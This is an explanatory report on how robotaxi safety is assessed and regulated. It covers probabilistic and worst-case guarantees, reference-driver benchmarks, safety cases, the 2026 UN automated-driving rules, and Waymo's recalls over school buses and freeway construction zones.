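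Real drivers accept less risk as they get closer to one another. Leung and colleagues expressed this as a limit on how quickly the margin between two cars may shrink. In simplified form,

db/dt ≥ −α(b)

where *b* is the margin, which is zero at contact, and α is a function learned from recordings of people weaving past each other on a highway without crashing. Suppose α(b) is half of *b* per second. Two cars with a margin of 20 metres may then close at up to 10 metres per second, but at 4 metres they may close at no more than 2. Leung and colleagues made the limits as tight as they could while still allowing for the recorded driving. They then repeated the game with an attacker who had to stay within them.

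The full worst-case method classed 10.9 per cent of the possible situations as unsafe, and the version with learned limits classed 9.8 per cent. The reduction is small, but much of it concerned cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, a common position for a robotaxi. Two simpler methods assumed that both cars would brake in a straight line or keep their present speed and direction. Each classed about 12 per cent as unsafe, including many situations in which the robotaxi could have escaped even a hostile driver.

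Leung and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who exceeds the learned limits invalidates the guarantee. Because the training data came from safe driving, drunk and malicious drivers are the most likely to exceed them. The method also considers only two cars at a time and looks two seconds ahead. It still rated some moments as unsafe in crash-free recordings of a Los Angeles highway.

### Why rare behaviour defeats probabilistic guarantees

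A planner can use probabilities instead of fixed limits. It predicts a region that will contain the other car's path with probability 1 − δ and keeps the vehicle out of that region, so the chance of a collision should be at most δ. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argued in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that such guarantees fail at the level of safety that driving requires.

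Cheng and colleagues first worked out how small δ, the probability of violating a guarantee, has to be. If a guarantee covers ten seconds of driving and δ is 0.001, the vehicle can violate it once every 10,000 seconds, or about every three hours. The smallest δ they found in earlier work was 0.001. They estimated that δ for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷ and called for 10⁻⁸, which is one violation in about 280,000 hours.

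Next, they used drone recordings of German highways to test how well common models predict rare movements. They made the task unrealistically easy by testing the models only on situations that closely resembled their training data, giving them the lane each driver was heading for, and requiring accurate predictions for only two seconds at a time.

The most common kind of model assumes that drivers' deviations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. It was reasonably accurate down to a δ of about 0.01. Below that, its estimates were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves did not help. A bell curve that describes attentive drivers well can greatly underestimate how often distracted drivers drift. Suppose a driver's position in the lane usually varies with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A bell curve gives a sideways move of a metre or more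 a probability of about 6 in 10 million. If 1 driver in 10,000 drifts that far while reading a message, the true probability is about 170 times higher.

Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular curve and draws a boundary around the required share of recorded paths. This works only if enough recorded paths fall outside the boundary to show where it should be. The amount of data needed grew in proportion to 1/δ and reached trillions of kilometres at δ = 10⁻⁸. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A known mathematical bound also grows in proportion to 1/δ, so a better method is unlikely to need much less data.

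Engineers can often use independent backups to avoid having to prove such a low failure rate for any single part. If two sensors each miss an object once in 10,000 times and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it once in 100 million times. Adding a second prediction model doesn't protect against a driver who suddenly swerves in the same way, because both models will fail to predict the swerve.

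A vehicle may drive more safely than these results allow its developer to prove. Another car that leaves its predicted region usually hits nothing, and the robotaxi can revise its plan many times in ten seconds. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes does not depend on measuring human behaviour to one part in 100 million. But a developer that claims a collision probability of 10⁻⁸ from a prediction model alone is relying on the shape of a probability distribution in a range where it has almost no data.

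Cheng and colleagues suggested going back to rules, in the form of contracts that prohibit certain behaviour between drivers. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. Such contracts would make predictions simpler and easier to inspect, but a malicious driver would break them on purpose. Like RSS, they make the vehicle's assumptions explicit, and somebody still has to decide whether those assumptions are reasonable.

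### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulations can use a human driver as the standard instead of setting a limit for every movement. UN Regulation 157, which is older and narrower than the 2026 United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Where it has no more specific requirement, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the text republished by the legal site Lexploria.

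To make that testable, the regulation describes two computer models of such a driver. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the driver in the first model lifts a foot from the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 metres per second squared, and then brakes, with the deceleration rising steadily over 0.6 seconds to a maximum of 7.59 metres per second squared.

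The second, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes harder as the danger increases. It reacts in 0.75 seconds, then brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared when it needs more space and up to 6 when a collision is close. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's full formulas. The regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins, based on a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

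Such differences can decide whether a crash counts as a failure. In the original cut-in, the Fuzzy Safety Model would stop closing on the other car with more than 2 metres to spare. If the car instead pulled in 5 metres ahead at the same speeds, the gap would shrink by 3.75 metres during the model's reaction time. The remaining 1.25 metres would be too short even for its hardest braking, so it would crash. A driver with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds would have 3.25 metres left and need about 2. A robotaxi that responded at once could avoid the collision by braking at just 2.5 metres per second squared. Using the Fuzzy Safety Model as the standard would therefore excuse a robotaxi's crash that a machine should avoid easily.

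The models also differ from real drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* applied both models to 38 cut-in near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a crash. The other was overly careful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because near-crashes include only cases where the driver avoided a crash, sometimes perhaps by luck. Even so, the paper concluded that the models need substantial improvement before they are suitable for regulations.

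### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a stricter benchmark called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. It models when such a driver would respond and what evasive action they would take. Waymo says nobody drives like this all the time, since even good drivers sometimes look away.

In its first comparison, Waymo (2022) used simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. NIEON, its model of a driver who is never distracted, avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. Such a driver is harder to beat than an average one, but Waymo designed both the benchmark and the vehicle, and the crashes came from one city. The company also used such tests before it removed the human driver in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco,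 and has since applied them to new software releases, according to Waymo (2022).

The test measures only how well the vehicle responds once a conflict has begun. A vehicle that got into conflicts twice as often could score just as well. The NIEON model starts with the same position and speed as Waymo's vehicle, so if the vehicle has approached a junction too fast, the model has too. The comparison also excludes crashes in which another car hits the vehicle from behind.

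Waymo now uses a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft. Waymo (2026) describes it as a more realistic version of the same approach. ReD is based on active inference, the theory that people constantly predict what will happen and act to keep events close to what they expect or want.

### Attributing simulated crashes

Xiao and colleagues used standards of human driving to sort crashes from simulations with hostile traffic. In their system, CARS, a learned model controls whichever nearby car poses the greatest threat and steers it towards the vehicle under test. After a collision, the software replays the encounter with the attacker on the same path and a reference driver braking in place of the tested vehicle. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the crash counts as the vehicle's failure. The replay tests whether a competent driver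 would have avoided the crash, whereas *SaFeR*'s escape check tested whether the best possible driving could have.

The table gives the percentage of collisions that each of three reference drivers would have avoided: the Fuzzy Safety Model, a Japanese model of a careful driver, and RSS. The first four rows compare CARS with three other ways of generating attacks, using recordings of city driving.

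| Method and traffic | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

On city streets, CARS caused 408 collisions. All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8 per cent of them, and none would have avoided 2.2 per cent. Some but not all would have avoided the remaining 24 per cent, so whether those crashes count as the vehicle's failure depends on which reference driver is chosen. A developer could hide many of them by reporting only the most favourable comparison, so Xiao and colleagues sensibly recommend showing where the reference drivers disagree.

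The advantage over the other methods is large, although SafeSim's figure comes from only about 29 collisions. The advantage seems to result mainly from how the attackers move. Their reward favours a sustained approach, which gives a reference driver time to brake. The reward has no term for whether a careful driver could have escaped, and the attribution check comes afterwards.

The reference drivers can brake but not steer, so the check misses crashes that a driver could have avoided only by steering, and 88.7 per cent is a minimum for the share of city collisions that were avoidable by braking or steering. This may also explain part of the drop at roundabouts, where cars approach from the side and braking alone is less useful. The attacker's fixed path introduces another error, because a real driver might react when the reference driver brakes. All the attackers were cars, and the vehicles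 under test ran research planners, so the study doesn't show how often a robotaxi would fail.

### Unavoidable crashes and defensive driving

There are good reasons to leave unavoidable crashes out of a list of failures. If they made up most of a test's crashes, improving the planner would barely change the result. Trying to eliminate them could also make the vehicle overcautious, like the car that Wang and colleagues adjusted for hostile jaywalkers.

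However, leaving them out can excuse poor defensive driving. Good drivers slow down beside a blocked lane because someone may pull out of it. Suppose a robotaxi passes a queue of cars in a blocked lane at 15 metres per second, and one pulls out 5 metres ahead at 10 metres per second. The Fuzzy Safety Model, which the test starts at the robotaxi's speed, also crashes, so the collision is not counted against the robotaxi. Starting at 12 metres per second, the same model would have avoided the collision with more than 2 metres to spare, so the robotaxi's mistake was not slowing down beforehand.

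This objection applies to NIEON and CARS, since both begin with the situation the vehicle has created. It is weaker against RSS, whose rules on following distance and limited visibility apply before any conflict starts. A vehicle could still obey these rules and drive poorly, for example by lingering in another driver's blind spot.

Developers can use a reference driver to identify failures to fix and still count every crash in the crash rate. A vehicle that repeatedly gets into situations it cannot escape would then have a high crash rate, even if each crash looked excusable on its own.

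Testers could also let the reference driver take over earlier, say ten seconds before the collision instead of two. It could then slow down beside the queue, and the test would count the robotaxi's failure to do so against it. But over ten seconds the other drivers would respond to the change in speed, and the car that pulled out might have waited or gone sooner. The earlier the reference driver takes over, the more the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what other people would do.

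## The safety case for putting a vehicle on the road

A developer deciding whether to release a robotaxi can draw on simulations, track tests and road driving. Simulations cover many encounters but model people imperfectly. Track tests use a real car but cover few encounters. Road driving involves real people, but they rarely do anything dangerous. A safety case combines this evidence in an argument that others can check.

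### A small safety case for inattentive cut-ins

Suppose a developer plans a robotaxi service on one city's streets at up to 15 metres per second. One danger is a driver who changes lanes without noticing the robotaxi. The developer claims the robotaxi will hit such drivers less than once in 10 million miles. The claim excludes cut-ins where a careful driver could not avoid a crash, and the developer counts those in the overall crash rate instead. The numbers here are invented.

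The collision rate is the frequency of these cut-ins multiplied by the chance that the robotaxi fails in one. Test vehicles with an operator at the wheel have encountered 200 cut-ins in 200,000 miles, or one every 1,000 miles, so the robotaxi must not fail in more than 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. It could fail by detecting the lane change too late or by responding badly, and the developer allows each type of failure in at most 1 in 20,000 cut-ins.

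By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 20,000 takes 60,000 trials without a failure. Even if none of the 200 real cut-ins led to a collision, they show only that the rate is below 1.5 per cent, a limit 300 times higher than the target. Most of the evidence must therefore come from other sources.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Reason to think it applies on the road | Remaining doubt |
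|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers cut in about once every 1,000 miles | 200 cases in 200,000 road miles | Test routes and hours match the planned service | Engineers judged attention from video |
| The robotaxi detects fewer than 1 in 20,000 too late | No late detections in recordings of 60,000 ordinary lane changes | The sensors are the same, and cars moving sideways look alike | Inattentive drivers may drift across unusually slowly |
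| It responds badly to fewer than 1 in 20,000 | No collisions in 60,000 simulated cut-ins | Simulated drivers use the gaps and speeds of the 200 real cases and never react to the robotaxi | 200 cases include few extreme ones |
| The real car brakes as the simulated one does | 300 track runs towards a soft dummy car, on wet and dry surfaces | The test car has the same brakes and tyres as the fleet | Tyres wear |

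If every subclaim holds, the limit on the collision rate is

1/1,000 × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000) = 1 in 10 million miles

This leaves no margin for error, and the count of 200 cut-ins could easily be 7 per cent too low by chance. Each of the two failure limits has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10 per cent. The developer can run more simulated cut-ins with little effort, but needs more driving to record more lane changes.

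The 200 real cut-ins can still be used to check the simulator. If it predicts hard braking in 40 of them but the test vehicles braked hard in 70, the simulated cut-ins are probably too gentle, and 60,000 successes in simulation are weak evidence that the vehicle can handle real cut-ins.

The safety case also depends on assumptions the developer has to state, such as an up-to-date map and ice-free roads. After a software update, the developer can rerun the recordings and simulations, but the evidence from real encounters still comes from the old version.

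### How to examine the doubts

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that separates the safety argument from the reasons for trusting it. The safety argument connects claims to evidence. A second argument, about confidence, examines each connection for three possible weaknesses:

- **Context.** The stated conditions may be wrong, for example if the service runs later at night than the tests did.
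- **Evidence.** The data may be unsound, for example if engineers mistook aggressive drivers for inattentive ones.
- **Inference.** The conclusion may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is accurate.

The developer gives reasons to believe each connection holds, identifies the remaining uncertainty, and argues that this uncertainty is too small to cause concern.

The weakest inference in the example is that the robotaxi will detect inattentive lane changes as reliably as ordinary ones. Suppose 1 in 10 inattentive drivers drifts across very slowly, and the robotaxi detects 1 in 1,000 of these drifts too late. These drifts alone would cause late detections in 1 in 10,000 cut-ins, twice the allowance. Recordings of attentive drivers might contain no such drifts, in which case adding more of those recordings would not reveal the problem. The developer would have to record slow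 drifts on the road or stage them.

Burton and Herd use a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow to explain why more data does not always help. The lowest level is chance in the world, such as whether a particular driver looks up in time. The second is statistical uncertainty, such as the margin of error on the 200 cut-ins, which more data reduces. The third is incomplete evidence, such as the missing slow drifts. At the highest level, the developer does not know enough about how the traffic works to give a reliable probability, which could happen if people began to treat robotaxis differently once they were common.

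Some researchers have tried to combine these doubts into one confidence score. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure of each of the four subclaims, and treats them as independent, would be 66 per cent sure of the whole argument. But Burton and Herd point out that such methods need reliable starting values, and here the 90 per cent is an opinion. They recommend combining measurements with reasoned argument and revising both after release, which is sensible because some of the doubts concern future traffic.

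### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

Two standards make this work more systematic. One is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published in 2020. It covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to consider, and it calls for an assessment independent of the people who built the case, but it sets no required mileage or pass mark. The developer also has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when part of the argument is no longer true. In the robotaxi example, one indicator could be the number of inattentive cut-ins per 1,000 miles. If that rate doubled, the claim would no longer have enough support, even if the robotaxi had not crashed.

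ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers shortcomings in the intended function. It mainly adds guidance on developing learned components, including their data. A developer following it would specify what the training and test data must contain, such as slow drifts at night, and check that they do. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full ISO standard.

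### The United Nations regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules consist of two matching texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139) under a 1998 treaty and UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 treaty.

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the developer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. The main requirements are:

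- **Safety management.** The developer needs procedures for controlling risk throughout the system's life, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company, according to Sidley.
- **Credible tests.** The evidence has to include simulation, track tests and road tests. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires developers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.
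- **Safety case.** An authority or assessor reviews the claims, arguments and evidence, and may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
- **Monitoring.** The vehicle records safety data. The developer has to notify authorities quickly of critical events and report wider trends periodically.

The January draft also requires the system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs lets developers apply this standard using either a model of a reference driver or data on how people behave, with no presumption that one approach is better. Since different reference-driver models can give different results for the same crash, the reviewing authority would have to decide whether each developer's choice was reasonable.

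### What it requires about other road users

Sidley quotes the draft's main requirements for encounters with other people. The system must "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. Its driving "shall not cause a collision", and if the system cannot avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, notes that the draft also covers priority vehicles and unreasonable disruption to traffic.

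In the cut-in example, the inattentive driver creates the danger, so the requirement not to cause a collision does not settle what the automated vehicle must do. The comparison with a careful driver covers this case, because a careful driver would brake for someone else's mistake. But the rules set no numerical limits on how late, how close or how frequent those mistakes can be. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators are expected to audit whether the developer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, so they would also review which kinds of drivers the developer chose to include.

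Developers also have to describe other road users and traffic as part of the operational design domain. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May, the drafters discussed whether animals should count as "other road users", and some objected that vehicles might then have to respond to insects. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group was due to discuss other road users, the careful-driver comparison and end-to-end systems at a meeting starting on 7 December 2026.

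### When the rules take effect and whom they bind

Reports of the vote gave different dates for when the rules would take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month, while an official told AFP, in a story carried by The Korea Herald, that this would happen in January 2027. The United Nations' formal notice (2026) supports the later date for Regulation No. 185. The notice is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

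The 1958 agreement has 62 members, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. This is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted on it, all in favour. Individual members can still decline to apply the regulation.

The regulation is binding on countries that apply it. They recognise one another's approvals, so a developer that obtains approval in one can sell the vehicle in the others. The European Union, Japan and South Korea belong to this system.

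Under the 1998 agreement, by contrast, the vote in June established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 at once, but the regulation is a template with no direct force in national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Members may set stricter rules and don't have to recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under this agreement. China is already writing mandatory national standards based on the text, with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

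### Release rules in the United States and Britain

American manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and act once the vehicles are on the road. No federal standard yet specifies how well an automated driving system must drive, so a robotaxi that has ordinary controls and meets the existing vehicle standards needs no federal approval of its driving software. States can impose their own conditions.

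A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet standards written for human drivers, in which case the manufacturer needs an exemption to sell it or use it commercially. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency changed its approach in June 2025 so that it can approve a small initial service and later widen or tighten the conditions as the system develops. The agency is also proposing to drop some requirements, such as windscreen wipers, for vehicles without manual controls.

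NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated driving in March 2026. American law requires such standards to be objective, which is hard to reconcile with a case-by-case safety argument. The United States voted for the UN text, but Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not write it into its own regulations.

For now, federal oversight depends heavily on crash reports. NHTSA received 517 crash reports for automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Consumer Reports wants companies to report their mileage too.

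Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government approval before an automated vehicle is released. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical basis for approval, while the Act adds British authorisation, operator licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. The government still has to write much of the detailed regulation.

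Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. Some of the people it consulted thought all three were too low. The British standard, a competent and careful driver, is stricter than the average driver, so Waymo's published comparison with average drivers, however favourable, cannot prove by itself that a vehicle meets it.

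### Who should judge the evidence

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers and developers of self-driving vehicles, supported the UN vote but wants the United States to keep self-certification. It argues that rules about a company's internal procedures do not guarantee any level of safety, and that outside reviewers would also make subjective judgements and may lack the technical capacity to assess a system in the full range of traffic. The Alliance objects that the draft does not specify how much validation is enough, and that an absolute ban on causing collisions does not allow for sensor limits, stopping distances and unpredictable road users.

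Consumer Reports replies that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. It wants NHTSA or independent experts to check the claims before release. But it agrees with the Alliance that "competent and careful" needs objective criteria. Without them, a company cannot know whether it complies, and a regulator cannot easily prove a violation.

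The industry is right that an outside reviewer cannot reproduce all the evidence. If an authority staged 30 cut-ins on a track and the robotaxi avoided every collision, the result would show only that its failure rate was below about 10 per cent. But the same tests could expose a false claim. If a developer claimed that its vehicle failed in 1 of 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, and this was true, the vehicle would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30, so a single failure would be a strong reason to doubt the claim.

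Independent review is most justified where the safety argument depends on judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether ordinary lane changes are good evidence about lane changes by inattentive drivers, and the developer has a commercial reason to say yes. A reviewer can challenge that judgement without running 60,000 tests, provided the developer shares the data and the reviewer understands the software.

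Reviewing documents has limits. In comments on draft European rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argued that an audit is not enough to show that a vehicle will obey another country's traffic laws, and that authorities should check this on that country's roads. It also objected that the draft required vehicles to anticipate danger but included no proper assessment of whether they did. Driving the robotaxi past a queue of stopped cars, for example, would show whether it slows down before anyone pulls out.

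## Failures on public roads and how well repairs worked

Some failures appear only after release, however carefully people have examined the safety case. The developer then has to find the cause, change the software and check that the change works. Waymo has had to do this since 2025 because its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses and drove into freeway construction zones. Both kinds of failure continued after a repair.

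In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles reports it to NHTSA as a recall. If the remedy is a software update, no car has to go to a workshop, and the company may file the report after it has updated the whole fleet.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

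The Austin school district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports that the company's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times by 20 November, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the robotaxi drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had counted six illegal passes since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

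Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a robotaxi waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature had not caused this before. The new predictions may well have been better in most traffic, which is presumably why Waymo released them, but they triggered the feature in a situation where driving on was dangerous.

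| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known incident caused by the fault |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January, 14 January and 25 March 2026 | Robotaxis pass more school buses in Austin |
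| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

### Did the November update work?

Austin's school district complained that five of its 19 cases happened after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing the software until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had it.

Later cases can't be explained that way. The district had counted 24 cases by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in roughly five weeks of term. The earlier rate would have produced seven or eight, but even if the rate had not changed, chance would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The update did not stop the illegal passes, and the counts are too small to show whether it reduced their rate.

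The illegal passes probably had more than one cause from the start. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its filing, while Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in illegal passes, which implies that some had happened before the increase. Atlanta's count, which goes back to May, suggests the same.

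In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that the agency did so because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. A query is not a finding that the repair failed, and the timing of the incidents doesn't show whether it did. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year has passed since. If there had been 12 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 50, most would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 70 per cent. Waymo's weekly mileage has also roughly doubled, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

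Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a robotaxi gets a citation only if somebody records the illegal pass and reports it. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but no such rate is public. According to School Bus Fleet, human drivers committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations that school year, but they also far outnumber robotaxis, so comparing the two would require a rate for each.

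### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. It was the first vehicle to stop, and three human drivers then passed the bus. The robotaxi sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but do not drive them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the extended stop arms and one more human driver followed, but nobody was hurt.

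This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause. It does not explain why the agent was wrong or describe what the agent could see.

The November update changed how a robotaxi chooses between blocking a bus and waiting for it, so it could hardly have prevented this. Any count of incidents after the update therefore mixes possible failures of the repair with other failures. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency's query will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

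Even very reliable agents make mistakes at this scale. Waymo's fleet encounters school buses thousands of times a week, according to its chief safety officer, quoted by Education Week (2026). If there were 5,000 encounters a week, the cars asked for help in one of every ten, and agents answered one in 500 questions wrongly, they would give one wrong answer a week on average.

If the agent wrongly answers "yes", the robotaxi waits and perhaps holds up traffic, but a wrong "no" is more dangerous because the robotaxi may drive past children. One remedy would be to let a car pass something that might be a school bus only if a second agent also answers "no". If the two agents' errors were independent, one wrong answer a week would become one in almost ten years. But both agents would see the same video, so they would probably share some errors, much as networks trained on the same data do.

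### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Construction and police activity later caused trouble. One of Waymo's engineering directors had said when the rides began that both could be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes 13 incidents. In six, on 11 and 19 April 2026, robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

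According to the filing, the software in the May incidents failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or both. The filing does not state how many cars each problem affected. Better information about planned closures may help a car that has missed a sign, but not one that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else. That could be why the changes made after April did not prevent the May incidents, though the filing does not give this explanation.

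The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that passengers returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, with other cities to follow. Waymo said it had used simulation and further testing in the meantime.

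On 5 November, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another robotaxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), video showed an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

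California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had happened despite the corrective action taken after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban stays until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept testing with specialists at the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

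The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. The first was filed because a car may, in "unusual circumstances", enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy. The second followed a collision at an intersection, where a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

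The public record does not explain the incursions of 5 November. The June software may have failed at its task, or the cars may have met a kind of closure it did not cover. The update's improved response to emergency vehicles may not have applied during the traffic break. According to the recall filing as amended on 2 July, that improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and no report places the traffic break in one.

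Waymo had similar difficulty with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, and Waymo made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Regulators have accepted some of Waymo's other repairs. In July 2025, NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation of 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, after Waymo updated its software. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the agency found no systemic safety violations.

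### Testing an update before release

Developers use regression testing to look for side effects like the one in August 2025. They rerun the old tests on the new software, compare the results with those of the previous version and examine any differences. A vehicle that used to wait behind a school bus and now drives on has regressed, even if its driving has otherwise improved.

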